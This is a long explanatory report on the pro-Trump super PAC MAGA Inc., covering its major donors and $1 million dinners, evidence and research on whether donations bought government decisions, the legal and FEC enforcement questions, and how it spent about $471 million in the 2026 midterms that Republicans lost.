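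United HealthCare Services, part of the country's largest health insurer, gave $5 million on January 14, six days before Trump took office. Its largest previous political gift was $200,000, according to the Brennan Center. The gift could help the company start on good terms with the new administration, which would oversee Medicare and Medicaid, both major sources of income for health insurers.

Tools for Humanity gave $5 million on the same day. The company makes eye-scanning devices that verify a user is human, and it developed the Worldcoin cryptocurrency. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded it. His personal donations in 2025 were small and went to Democrats, and the filing does not show whether he took part in the company's decision to donate.

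Musk gave $5 million on June 27, a few weeks after his public falling-out with Trump and shortly after he expressed regret over it. But within days he was again attacking Trump's tax and spending bill and promising to support Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who opposed it. Musk still went on to give Republicans far more in 2026.

Sprecher, who runs the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, gave $5 million on June 25. The committee then reassigned half of it to his wife, Kelly Loeffler, who already led the Small Business Administration. The mid-year report lists her employer as "US Government". NOTUS found that she was the only cabinet official to donate in the first half of 2025.

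Elizabeth Fago's $1 million gift on April 3 attracted attention because Trump pardoned her son, Paul Walczak, a few weeks later. Walczak had pleaded guilty to tax crimes. According to the Brennan Center, his pardon application mentioned his mother's political donations. This is stronger evidence of a connection than the timing alone, because it shows that Walczak's side thought the donations were relevant, but it doesn't show how much weight Trump gave them.

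### Dinner with the president

MAGA Inc. raised some of its money by selling seats at dinners with Trump. Besides the $1 million candlelight dinners, it held a "Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner" at $1.5 million a seat, Public Citizen found. The dinners took place at Trump's properties in Florida and Virginia, starting at Mar-a-Lago on March 1, 2025.

The dates in the mid-year report suggest that this dinner mattered, although the report does not connect gifts to events. From February 20 to 28, 14 large donors gave a total of $47.6 million, more than a quarter of what the committee received in six months. They included Warren, Energy Transfer, Extremity Care, Blockchain.com, Ondo Finance and United Wholesale Mortgage.

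One of those gifts fits the price of a seat almost too neatly to be chance. Schiermeyer's coins, which he gave in January, had been worth $401,440.06. On February 26, Blockchain Game Partners, the company behind Gala Games, gave $598,559.94:

$401,440.06 + $598,559.94 = $1,000,000.00.

Schiermeyer or his company was clearly aiming for a $1 million total, and three days later MAGA Inc. held a dinner at that price. Zimmerman's $1.5 million in April likewise matched the price of the crypto and AI dinner. Neither match proves that the donor attended, and some people gave round sums without going to any dinner. Dinner prices also cannot explain the largest gifts, since Warren and his company gave enough to buy 25 seats.

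The dinners offered donors time with Trump in a small group, where a business owner could describe a problem to him directly without asking for anything in return for the donation. Lobbyists also provide access to officials, but rarely to the president himself. A conversation over dinner also leaves no public record.

Trump's businesses also made some money from the fundraising. NOTUS found that in the first half of 2025 MAGA Inc. spent about $40,000 at Mar-a-Lago and $20,000 at Trump's golf club in Northern Virginia. Those sums were trivial next to what the committee raised, and the dinners mattered to Trump mainly for the money they brought into the fund.

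### Securing American Greatness

The nonprofit Securing American Greatness gave MAGA Inc. $21.25 million in 2025, about 7% of the committee's receipts for the year. Only Foris DAX, the Brockmans, and Energy Transfer combined with Warren gave more. The nonprofit's first gift, $13.75 million, arrived on June 30, the last day the mid-year report covered, so it increased the balance that MAGA Inc. announced a month later.

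The nonprofit does not name its donors, but Issue One, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on political money, has identified three who gave it $26 million. It is still unclear whose money reached MAGA Inc., because the nonprofit pools donations and also spends on other causes.

It is also unclear when the original donors gave. The nonprofit reported having almost $84 million at the start of 2025, enough to cover everything it gave MAGA Inc. that year and the more than $4 million it spent on a proposed ballot measure in Utah. The $21.25 million could have come entirely from people who wanted Trump to win in 2024, or partly from companies with business before his administration in 2025. Reporters could compare the dates of Sokolov's gift and his company's license application because MAGA Inc. had to name him, but they cannot do the same for a donor who gave through the nonprofit.

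Other ways of giving reveal more about the donor. When the burger-chain owner Lynsi Snyder-Ellingson gave through a company called Alpha Foxtrot, MAGA Inc. had to name her as well. But a filing can still name only companies. TG Holdings, a Florida company, gave $100 on January 14, 2025, and $1 million the next day. MAGA Inc. attributed both gifts to another company, Transatlantic Group Ltd., and named no person behind it.

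A donor to Securing American Greatness is free to tell Trump's fundraisers about the gift, so an official who could help that donor might know about the money even though voters do not.

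## Whether the donations bought government decisions

Most of the decisions that helped MAGA Inc.'s donors have an ordinary explanation when considered individually. Either the agency was already changing course, or rivals that had given nothing got the same benefit. Watchdog groups and reporters have therefore looked at the donors as a group, reasoning that so many coincidences together are hard to believe. Political scientists and economists have studied what donations buy in general, and courts have ruled on how much of that is criminal.

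### What the tallies count

In a release on its website, Public Citizen counted 58 donors who gave $1 million or more in the first half of 2025 and matched the most prominent to lawsuits, investigations and pending rules. It attributed $73.2 million to corporations, $49.2 million to billionaires and $41.7 million to the cryptocurrency industry. These categories overlap. Foris DAX, for example, is both a corporation and a crypto donor.

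In February 2026 the Brennan Center separated donors whose industries gained from Trump's policies from donors who benefited personally. Its examples of personal benefits were four government posts and two pardons for donors' relatives. One of the posts went to Warren Stephens, who gave $2 million and is ambassador to the United Kingdom. This test is stricter than Public Citizen's because it doesn't count policies that help a whole industry, such as looser drilling rules. The six examples would be fewer than one in ten of the roughly 80 people and companies that gave MAGA Inc. $1 million or more in 2025, though the Brennan Center did not present its list as complete.

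In June 2026, CNN looked at the donors in MAGA Inc.'s latest monthly report. According to the passage quoted by the news digest Political Wire, at least four of the five who had given $1 million or more had federal contracts or were trying to influence a policy. CNN called the evidence "circumstantial" but the list "long".

Crosby and Sims (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money*, set gifts beside later decisions by date. They granted that correlation is not causation and then called the cases a pattern. Their examples vary a good deal in strength:

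- **CesiumAstro.** The investor Phillip Sarofim gave $1 million on August 21, 2026. On September 9 the government's Export-Import Bank raised its loan to CesiumAstro, a satellite company he backs, to $280 million. The bank had already authorized $185 million in January, so most of the loan came before this gift.
- **QOL Medical.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accused the drug company of misleading providers and gave it 15 days to respond. Its chief executive gave MAGA Inc. $1 million within those 15 days, and by July the agency had taken no further step. A few weeks of silence from a regulator is weak evidence of anything.
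- **The Yocha Dehe Wintun Nation.** This California tribe gave $2 million while the Interior Department was reconsidering whether another tribe could build a competing casino. The department had already sided with the Yocha Dehe once, after they gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Here one party's gain was another's loss, so a general policy of deregulation does not explain the decision.

Crosby and Sims's strongest case concerns the tobacco company Reynolds American, which gave $5 million in April 2026. They report that Trump met its executives at one of his golf courses two days later, and the executives complained about a ban on fruit-flavored vapes. Trump called the FDA commissioner before the meeting ended. Within a week, Reynolds and other tobacco companies had permission to sell the vapes, and the commissioner reportedly resigned in protest.

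In this account, the president acted in response to a request made in person, while most of the other cases rest only on the dates of a donation and a government decision. The account is good evidence that access to Trump changed a decision, but it doesn't show whether the $5 million got Reynolds the meeting. A large tobacco company might have gotten one anyway.

Watchdogs have run similar counts on Trump's other funds. *Lockheed, Palantir, and Amazon helped fund Trump's White House ballroom* (Gioino, 2026) reports that corporate donors to the ballroom received more than $50 billion in new or expanded federal contracts in six months. Of the 27 known corporate donors, 14 gained government business, according to Political Wire (2026), quoting The Washington Post. Public Citizen found at least 17 corporate donors to the inaugural fund whose federal cases the administration had dropped or paused,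 according to The National Memo's *Outrage Over 'Bribery' As Trump Does Favors For Firms That Funded Inaugural*.

### The companies that gave nothing

CNN's four out of five sounds like a strong pattern. Whether it is one depends on companies that appear in no donor list.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies that could each afford to give $1 million, five give, and four of those five have federal business. The table shows two scenarios in which CNN's count would be the same.

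| | Donors with federal business | Non-donors with federal business |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 4 of 5 (80%) | 796 of 995 (80%) |
| World B | 4 of 5 (80%) | 199 of 995 (20%) |

The number of donors with federal business is evidence of why they give only if donors are more likely than others to have such business. If they were four times as likely, for example, that would suggest that companies give because they want something.

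Five companies is also a very small sample. If half of all such companies had federal business, at least four of five chosen at random would have it about 19% of the time.

The real world is probably closer to A than to B. CNN's test covers any company with a federal contract or a policy it hopes to influence, which describes most large companies. Political giving is also common. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) found that 74% of the sampled firms had made at least one political contribution between the 2008 and 2024 elections. That figure includes gifts of any size, though, and seven-figure checks to a sitting president's super PAC are much rarer.

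Having business before the government also doesn't show that a donor got a favorable decision. A better test would compare outcomes for donors and non-donors. Suppose agencies had open cases against 100 companies, 20 of which had donated, and dropped 10 of the donors' cases. If they also dropped 40 of the other 80, both groups had half their cases dropped. If they dropped only 16 of the 80, donors' cases were dropped two and a half times as often.

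Public Citizen tracks federal enforcement against corporations whether or not they donated, so it already has much of the data this comparison needs. Its researchers wrote for Progressive Hub that 71 companies facing at least 102 federal actions gave $57 million to the inauguration. Baab (2026), in *Trump canceled or stopped enforcement against 166 corporations in his first year*, reports a later count from the same group and notes that many of the 166 were donors. If both counts draw on the same cases, at least 95 of the 166 had not given to the inauguration, even if all 71 donors got relief. Some of those 95 may have given to MAGA Inc. or the ballroom, but the leniency reached well beyond the inaugural donors. The comparison still needs the number of non-donors that asked for leniency and did not get it.

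Even if donors clearly got better outcomes than non-donors, that alone would not show that their donations were the cause. Companies with the most at stake have the most reason to donate, and they also hire the best lawyers and lobbyists. Lockheed and Palantir, which both donated to the ballroom, would have won federal contracts in any six-month period.

The comparison can also understate the effect of donations. If one donor persuades the president to change a policy for a whole industry, companies that gave nothing benefit too, so donors and non-donors look the same even though the money mattered. The vape decision could be such a case. Because of this possibility, the fact that rivals got the same treatment without donating is weaker evidence in the donors' favor.

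Comparing donors with their own past avoids some of these problems. Lubin, in *Trump's biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*, describes an NBC News analysis that found a dozen people who gave MAGA Inc. at least $1 million and had never given that much to any other federal cause. Long-held party loyalty poorly explains these gifts. Something about this president or this moment prompted them, and the motive could have been hope of a favor, fear of being left out, or real enthusiasm.

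### What the parties say

The White House referred questions about the January 2026 disclosures to MAGA Inc., which says it exists to help candidates who back Trump's agenda. Donors who answered reporters rejected any suggestion of favors or, like Greg Brockman, said they were supporting good policy.

These replies are weak evidence either way, since people would say much the same whether or not they had bought a favor. Specific claims are more useful because someone can check them. For example, Brockman's statement that he backed policies friendly to AI is consistent with the other large gift he made that year.

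Jon Golinger of Public Citizen called the fundraising "a legalized shakedown". On that view, donors give mainly to avoid trouble rather than to win favors. A company that gave out of fear and was then left alone would have gotten what it paid for, but counting favors would not reveal that.

### An experiment on access

The ideal test would give money to some politicians at random and track what they did. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) came close without giving out any money. In the summer of 2013, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking congressional cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. CREDO Action asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet with about a dozen of the group's local members who had donated to political campaigns.

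Every prospective guest was a donor, but only some offices were told. The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three with similar records and districts, then randomly picked one office in each set to receive an email about "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email about "local constituents". Because the assignment was random, a large difference in the replies could be attributed to the wording.

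| Highest-ranking person offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Telling offices that the group's members were donors made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but it made a meeting with someone senior much more likely. Eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. The effect is very probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because these numbers are small.

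The email did not say that the guests had given to that member, so staff were not simply repaying a gift. They may have hoped for a future donation or assumed that donors were better informed. Kalla and Broockman also allow that describing the guests as donors may have made the group seem more serious about the bill.

The experiment did not show that access changed policy. The bill never came to a vote, and only nine of the 191 members later cosponsored it, in the same proportion in each group. That is too few to rule out an effect.

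### Share prices after close elections

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked for the benefits of corporate donations in share prices. If politicians repay donors with valuable favors, investors should bid up a company's shares as soon as they learn that a politician it funded has won. But successful companies tend to back winners, so a simple comparison of winners' and losers' donors would mislead. The researchers therefore focused on very close races, where luck largely decided which companies had backed the winner.

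The researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes data on nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that across 18,744 races, a win by a candidate a company had donated to raised the company's share price by an average of 0.05%, too little to distinguish from zero. A second test followed betting odds during 119 Senate races and also found no significant effect.

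The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value. For the median company, worth about $1 billion, that ceiling is

0.3% × $1 billion = $3 million.

The median company gave only $3,750 in an election cycle, so this method could miss a benefit worth hundreds of times the donation. The study is strong evidence that ordinary corporate donations don't greatly improve companies' fortunes, but much weaker evidence that they aren't worth the money.

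Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, compared companies that had backed winners and losers in close special elections to Congress and found that their values differed by 1.7% to 6.8%. Special elections are useful because few other political events move prices on the same day, but close ones are rare, so the larger study deserves more weight. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined share prices around major rulings on political money and found no apparent effect, although the rulings affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving.

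The returns are easier to see in Brazil. *The Spoils of Victory* (2015) compares companies whose candidates for Congress narrowly won or lost. Public works firms that backed a winner from the ruling party could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times their donations. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) likewise finds that firms connected to winning Brazilian mayors became more likely to get public contracts. Brazil's contracting rules differ from America's, but these studies are relevant to gifts that please a president because they look at politicians close to the people who award contracts.

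No comparable study has isolated the effect of giving to MAGA Inc., but research on the current administration shows how much a single presidential decision can be worth to companies. In February 2025, Trump halted new enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials. Malesky and co-authors found that the share prices of companies previously targeted under that law rose about 0.69 percentage points more that day than market trends predicted. That is more than twice the upper limit that Fowler and his colleagues put on the value of one friendly politician. The study measured the decision's value to these companies but did not examine whether donations influenced it.

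### From a member of Congress to a president

The share-price research is a poor guide to gifts as large as those in the January filing. Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million is more than 6,000 times what the median company in the study gave in a whole election cycle. The law lets a corporate PAC give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, which a senator could replace with one good evening of fundraising.

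The recipient's power matters even more. A president can pardon someone, nominate an ambassador, or call the head of the FDA, while a member of Congress has one vote among 535 and can write letters to agencies. Spenkuch pointed out that even within Congress, the close-election method misses the most powerful members because they seldom face close races.

The method also depends on donors who gave before they knew who would win. MAGA Inc.'s 2025 donors gave to a president already in office, so there was no losing side to compare them with. Many were individuals or private companies with no share price to measure. And an average across thousands of companies can be close to zero even if a few gained a great deal, which is what critics of MAGA Inc. allege.

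Some differences make influence less likely. Trump cannot run again, so he does not need money for a campaign of his own. By late 2025 MAGA Inc. had so much money that another $1 million barely changed its balance. Large gifts to a president also attract reporters, unlike a $2,500 check to a committee member. Trump also often agreed with his donors before they gave. Spenkuch made this point about the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which Trump approved in 2017 after the energy industry gave his campaign nearly $1 million. Trump had supported the industry from the start of his candidacy, so the donations may not have changed his decision.

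The finding on access applies better to MAGA Inc. Kalla and Broockman's guests were ordinary donors who offered no particular sum, and Congress members' offices still treated them differently. The two researchers, writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, asked readers to imagine how much more easily big donors could get a hearing. MAGA Inc. sold seats at dinners with Trump for $1 million or more.

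Ambassadorships are the clearest personal reward a president can give. Under the Foreign Service Act of 1980, campaign contributions should not be a factor in choosing ambassadors, but presidents of both parties have ignored this for decades. Landa and Stephens together gave $7 million, and both got posts. Two cases are too few to show how much the money mattered. A proper comparison would require knowing how often equally wealthy and loyal supporters got an embassy without giving. Donors are also often the president's friends, which makes it hard to separate the influence of money from that of friendship.

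### What prosecutors would have to prove

*The appearance and the reality of quid pro quo corruption* (Robertson, Winkelman and colleagues, 2016) starts from the Supreme Court's rule that campaign-finance limits must target quid pro quo corruption or its appearance. A quid pro quo is an exchange of a payment for an official act. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in *Citizens United*, "Ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption." Chief Justice John Roberts said the same in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) of the general gratitude that politicians feel toward their supporters.

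The reasoning is that elected officials are supposed to respond to the people who back them. Voters and donors both support candidates in the hope of getting certain policies. If it were a crime to help a supporter, a politician who kept a campaign promise could face prosecution, and prosecutors could go after almost any politician they chose. Critics answer that although every citizen has one vote, very few can pay $1 million to attend a dinner. Kalla and Broockman's results lend some support to that objection, because officials have limited time and meeting donors leaves less of it for others.

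A donation followed by a welcome decision is not enough to prove that an official committed extortion. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that an official who takes a campaign contribution commits extortion only if the money came in return for an explicit promise to perform, or not perform, an official act. A year later, in *Evans v. United States*, it ruled that prosecutors need not show that the official kept the promise. The deal need not be in writing, and a jury may infer it from what people said and did.

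The act must also be official. In 2016 the Court threw out the conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia who had accepted $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman. The justices held that arranging a meeting or hosting an event was not an official act, but that pressing another official to make a formal decision could be.

Under these rules, the golf-course meeting was lawful access, however much Reynolds had paid, but Trump's call to the FDA could count as pressure for an official act. A prosecutor would still need evidence that Reynolds gave the $5 million, and Trump accepted it for his super PAC, on the understanding that Trump would call the FDA. Crosby and Sims report no such understanding.

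A case against Trump himself would face another obstacle. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity for their use of core constitutional powers, such as pardons, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Prosecutors in a bribery case may show what a president took and what he publicly did, but they may not probe the official act using his advisers' testimony or his private records, which would often be the best evidence. Prosecutors also work for a Justice Department that answers to the president. The lack of charges is therefore poor evidence that no exchange took place.

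### "My money that I control"

The Campaign Legal Center's September 2026 complaint rests on a ban, in force for more than twenty years, on federal officeholders' use of "soft money", meaning money outside the federal limits on amounts and sources. Officeholders may not direct or spend such money in federal elections, and committees they control may not accept it. If Trump controls MAGA Inc., the committee broke the law by accepting gifts above the federal limits, whether or not any donor got something in return.

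The evidence that Trump controls MAGA Inc. is what he said in public over four weeks. On August 7, 2026, an interviewer from Punchbowl News said his allies controlled the group. "Not my allies, I control it", he replied. Two weeks later he told reporters that he would spend "a lot" of its money on Republican candidates he thought were good. On September 4, in the Oval Office, he called it "my money that I control". When a reporter asked how he decided on spending, he answered, "I sit down and I say, 'let's do this, let's do that.'"

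Three such statements are hard to dismiss as a slip. But Trump also told the Oval Office reporters that the super PAC had "close to a billion dollars", when its most recent report showed just over $400 million. MAGA Inc. could argue that he was boasting about a fund that other people ran. His spending forecast was more accurate. He said he would put $400 million to $500 million into the midterms, and the committee spent $471 million. That suggests he knew the plan, but it doesn't prove he made it. Investigators could settle that question with messages and testimony from the people who placed the orders.

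A MAGA Inc. spokesperson called the complaint "frivolous", according to Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026). That is a weak answer, because the president himself claimed the control that the law forbids. A finding against Trump would show that donors had put millions into a fund directed by the official who could help them, but not that anyone bought a decision. The legal case for unlimited gifts assumes that such funds are independent.

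### A commission without enough members

The FEC could not act on the complaint when it arrived. The commission has six seats and needs four members to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, after Trump fired the Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub and two Republicans resigned. A third Republican left that October, and two Democrats remained. The commission lacked a quorum for most of the 2026 campaign.

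NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that Trump went more than nine months without naming replacement commissioners. He chose two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, and the Republican Senate left them waiting until after the election. Shana Broussard, one of the two remaining Democrats on the commission, wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four."

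Campaign-finance law stayed in force while the FEC lacked a quorum, and the commission can enforce the law once it has a quorum again. Garrett (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Justice Department kept its power to bring criminal cases. But a backlog built up at the FEC. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, puts it at more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

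People who file complaints can sue the FEC for taking too long, and if it ignores a court order to act, the law lets them sue the alleged violator directly. Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, has tried this in another case. The FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) shows the difficulty of doing so, because the agency told the court that it did not have enough commissioners for a quorum.

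The FEC was close to regaining its quorum in December 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected the Senate to confirm Stow and Woodson on the evening of December 7, before Democrats took over the chamber in January. The FEC would then have two members from each party and could hold meetings and decide cases again. But opening an investigation takes four votes, so all four members would have to agree.

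The "my money" complaint would then need the votes of both commissioners Trump had just nominated. But the five-year limit on penalties for his 2026 remarks and spending runs until 2031, so a later commission under a different president could still take up the case.

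## How the money was spent in the 2026 midterms

MAGA Inc. spent nearly all its money in 2026, and Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), reported that the committee ended the elections with "practically nothing left in the bank". Most of the money went first to two other committees, which makes it harder to connect a donor with a race. The losses alone don't prove that the spending was a waste, as critics have called it, though the critics may be partly right.

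### The account for 2026

MAGA Inc.'s report of December 3, 2026, carries the account from New Year's Day to November 23, 20 days after the election:

$304,395,525.76 + $170,301,294.10 − $471,204,500.05 = $3,492,319.81.

The committee reported no debts. It spent $471 million in 2026 and roughly $8.5 million in 2025, for a total of about $480 million over the two-year election cycle. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) incorrectly gives the 2026 figure as the total for the whole cycle.

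The committee held nearly $416 million at the start of September and spent nearly $277 million between then and mid-October, according to the Associated Press story *'It's more than any president has ever spent'* (Beaumont, 2026). The amounts marked "about" in the table are calculated from these figures and the December report.

| Period in 2026 | Received | Spent | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
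| January 1 to August 31 | about $135 million | about $24 million | nearly $416 million |
| September 1 to October 14 | about $25 million | nearly $277 million | $164,291,863.46 |
| October 15 to November 23 | $9,949,808.68 | $170,749,352.33 | $3,492,319.81 |
| All | $170,301,294.10 | $471,204,500.05 | $3,492,319.81 |

About 95% of the year's spending came after August. In the first eight months, the committee mainly raised money, and its balance grew by more than $110 million.

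Miriam Adelson was the most important new donor. PaidForPolitics ranks her with Foris DAX at the top of the donor list, but she was not among the largest donors of 2025, so most of her money must have arrived in 2026. Beaumont also names the businesswoman Diane Hendricks, the casino magnate Steve Wynn and Stephen Schwarzman, who had already given $5 million in 2025. Foris DAX and Reynolds American each gave $5 million by the end of April 2026.

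Trump still has some political money elsewhere. Never Surrender Inc., a group he has some control over, held nearly $55 million, according to Inquisitr's summary of newspaper reports. Save America, his older PAC, had $170,598 and owed nearly $7.8 million, mostly for legal bills.

### From Tennessee to Texas

MAGA Inc.'s first race was the December 2025 special election in Tennessee. It spent $1.7 million there, $844,000 to support Matt Van Epps and $846,000 to oppose the Democrat, Aftyn Behn, according to PaidForPolitics. Van Epps won and kept the seat Republican.

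The committee then limited its spending, as its leaders had planned. In February, people familiar with the strategy told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Trump meant to support loyalists in competitive primaries, punish lawmakers who had crossed him, and save money to spend heavily in the closest states and districts in the final two months.

MAGA Inc. spent very little openly on the primaries. Outside Tennessee and the general election, its independent expenditures came to only about $1 million, according to PaidForPolitics' figures. Trump still helped defeat several longtime Republican incumbents that year. His endorsement cost nothing, and the fund was a threat even when the money wasn't spent.

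Candidates in close general-election races needed advertisements. By July, Salon (2026) asked whether Trump would use his $400 million to help his party. Democratic candidates in key Senate races were raising more than their opponents, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia had raised nearly $98 million. Republicans in battleground states wanted Trump to start spending, and some complained that he was doing too little for Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, whom he had endorsed for the Senate.

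MAGA Inc. made its first large general-election purchase in the Texas Senate race. The $10 million advertising purchase was dated September 4, according to Martinez (2026) in *Trump's Super PAC Drops $10 Million in Texas Senate Race*. Paxton had beaten the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn, in a May runoff with Trump's help. By September he was slightly behind the Democrat, James Talarico, a 37-year-old state representative, in a state where Republicans normally win easily. Cornyn might have needed less help, so Trump's choice of candidate may have added to what MAGA Inc. spent in Texas.

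On the day of the purchase, Trump promised to use whatever was necessary but said he could keep some of the fund's money for the 2028 elections, according to the Associated Press' *MAGA Inc. to spend $10 million in Texas Senate race* (2026).

The larger effort began four days later under another name. Raw Story's *Cryptic group dumps mystery cash on flailing GOP races* (2026) reported that No Going Back PAC, a new super PAC, had reserved $25.8 million in advertising for six Senate races and one House race. By October 21, MAGA Inc. and two affiliated groups had together spent more than $256 million on advertising, according to AdImpact, which tracks political advertising.

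Political Wire's *MAGA Inc. Plots Final Midterm Money Moves* (2026) quotes a Politico report that in mid-October the committee planned to abandon the less attainable House races and concentrate on key Senate seats. Trump's officials considered Ohio, Alaska and Iowa increasingly critical to keeping the majority. The committee disbursed more than $170 million between October 15 and November 23, including $101.5 million transferred to its two affiliates before the end of October.

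### Where a donor's dollar went

MAGA Inc. reported $42.4 million of its 2026 spending as independent expenditures. For each of those payments, the committee has to name the candidate and state whether the money supported or opposed them. It reported the other $428.8 million, or 91% of the total, as "other disbursements". Those entries have to name the recipient and state the payment's purpose, but the recipient may be another committee or an advertising firm, so the entry may not show which race the money was spent on.

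Greenwood found that $265 million went to No Going Back PAC and about $61.5 million to Safety & Affordability PAC. The table breaks down the money MAGA Inc. had available in 2026, its opening balance plus the year's receipts. The last column applies the same proportions to $25 million, the amount Greg and Anna Brockman gave in 2025.

| Use | Amount | Share of the $474.7 million available | Share of a $25 million gift |
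|---|---|---|---|
| No Going Back PAC | $265.0 million | 56% | $14.0 million |
| Safety & Affordability PAC | $61.5 million | 13% | $3.2 million |
| Independent expenditures | $42.4 million | 9% | $2.2 million |
| All other disbursements | $102.3 million | 22% | $5.4 million |
| Left on November 23 | $3.5 million | 1% | $0.2 million |

The last column is an average because all the gifts went into one pool. The committee spent over 99% of what it had, so the average is a reasonable guide to what each donor helped finance. The spending often had little to do with the donors' own interests. For example, an AI executive and a cryptocurrency exchange helped pay for the first Texas advertisements, which accused Talarico of wanting higher taxes and promised that Paxton would cut them for families and first-time homebuyers.

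The FEC's *NO GOING BACK PAC INC* page shows that the committee registered as a super PAC on September 1, 2026, and files monthly. It has to name MAGA Inc. as a donor and report its own independent expenditures by candidate. A reader can therefore trace an advertisement's funding from No Going Back PAC to MAGA Inc., and then to the people and companies that gave to MAGA Inc. The tracing stops early only when a donor is a dark-money group such as Securing American Greatness.

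The extra step takes time as well as effort. No Going Back PAC's report for September was not due until October 20, six weeks after it reserved its first advertisements and two weeks before the election. Reporters had linked it to Trump's operation by then, but most viewers would have seen only the committee's name on the screen. That may have been an advantage of using new committees, because a name like "Safety & Affordability PAC" does not suggest a link to Trump, whose approval ratings were low.

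MAGA Inc. reports the $265 million in transfers as spending, and No Going Back PAC reports the same money again when it buys advertisements. Adding the two committees' totals to estimate the cost of the midterms counts that money twice.

Some of the $102.3 million in the fourth row also paid for advertising. Greenwood reports that nearly $25 million went to Del Ray Media, a Virginia firm that buys airtime, in the last weeks. Only $7.2 million of that was an independent expenditure, against Talarico. Another $31 million went to the digital firm Momentum Digital Strategy to support Republicans such as Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. MAGA Inc. reported $7.8 million in independent expenditures for the whole period, so it must have entered nearly all of the $31 million as other disbursements.

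Smaller sums went to other kinds of campaigning. The committee paid $1.3 million for field consulting, $1.1 million for text messages and $471,000 for polls. It gave $1.45 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund and $1 million to the Freedom Caucus Fund, which supports the most conservative House Republicans.

The largest share went to television. According to Inquisitr's summary, MAGA Inc. and its two affiliates sent more than $215 million through Del Ray Media, much of which went on to local stations, and another $103.2 million through a second buyer, MHB Media. The combined amount equals about two-thirds of what MAGA Inc. spent in 2026.

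### The results

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3, according to the Associated Press article *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026). They gained nine Senate seats and will hold 56. On December 3, the day MAGA Inc. filed its report, they won a close race in Minnesota for their 260th House seat, the most either party had held in more than three decades.

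Talarico beat Paxton to become the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. MAGA Inc. spent $30.1 million opposing Talarico and $7.5 million supporting Paxton, and its affiliates added more. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) cites a Texas Tribune report that advertising in the primary and general elections came to nearly $590 million. MAGA Inc.'s $37.6 million in direct spending equals about 6% of that.

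Talarico had raised more than Paxton, and candidates can buy airtime at lower rates than outside groups pay. A dollar given to Talarico's campaign therefore bought more television than a dollar given to a super PAC. MAGA Inc. faced this disadvantage in every race it entered.

Republicans lost less because of money than because voters were unhappy about high prices and the war with Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm anyway. Texas Republicans also lost the governorship, when Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott. Abbott was an incumbent without Paxton's problems, so his defeat suggests that the swing in Texas was due to much more than one weak candidate.

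### What the 1% figure covers

According to PaidForPolitics, 1% of MAGA Inc.'s general-election money in called races backed the winner. That figure covers only the $41.3 million the committee spent directly for or against candidates in 66 races, which is less than 9% of its 2026 spending. It excludes the transfers to No Going Back PAC and Safety & Affordability PAC, which totaled almost eight times as much.

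MAGA Inc.'s success rate mostly reflects Paxton's loss in the Texas Senate race, which accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the $41.3 million in direct spending. After that loss, the rate could not have been much higher than 10% even if every other candidate the group backed had won. The rate also leaves out the Tennessee special election, which would have raised it to about 5%.

A broader count would probably look bad too. Democrats won in Ohio and Iowa, two of the three states that Trump's officials had considered critical in October. The financier and commentator Steve Rattner calculated that Republicans spent more than $1 billion on races they lost, according to *Trump Humiliated as Numbers Guru Exposes Huge Election Money Pit* (Fiallo, 2026).

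Any success rate mostly reflects which races a group enters. Suppose a super PAC spends in ten races where its candidates would otherwise lose by three points, and its advertisements gain each candidate two points. All ten still lose, so its success rate is 0% even though the advertisements worked every time. If it spends the same money on ten incumbents who were certain to win, its success rate is 100% even though the spending did not change any of the results.

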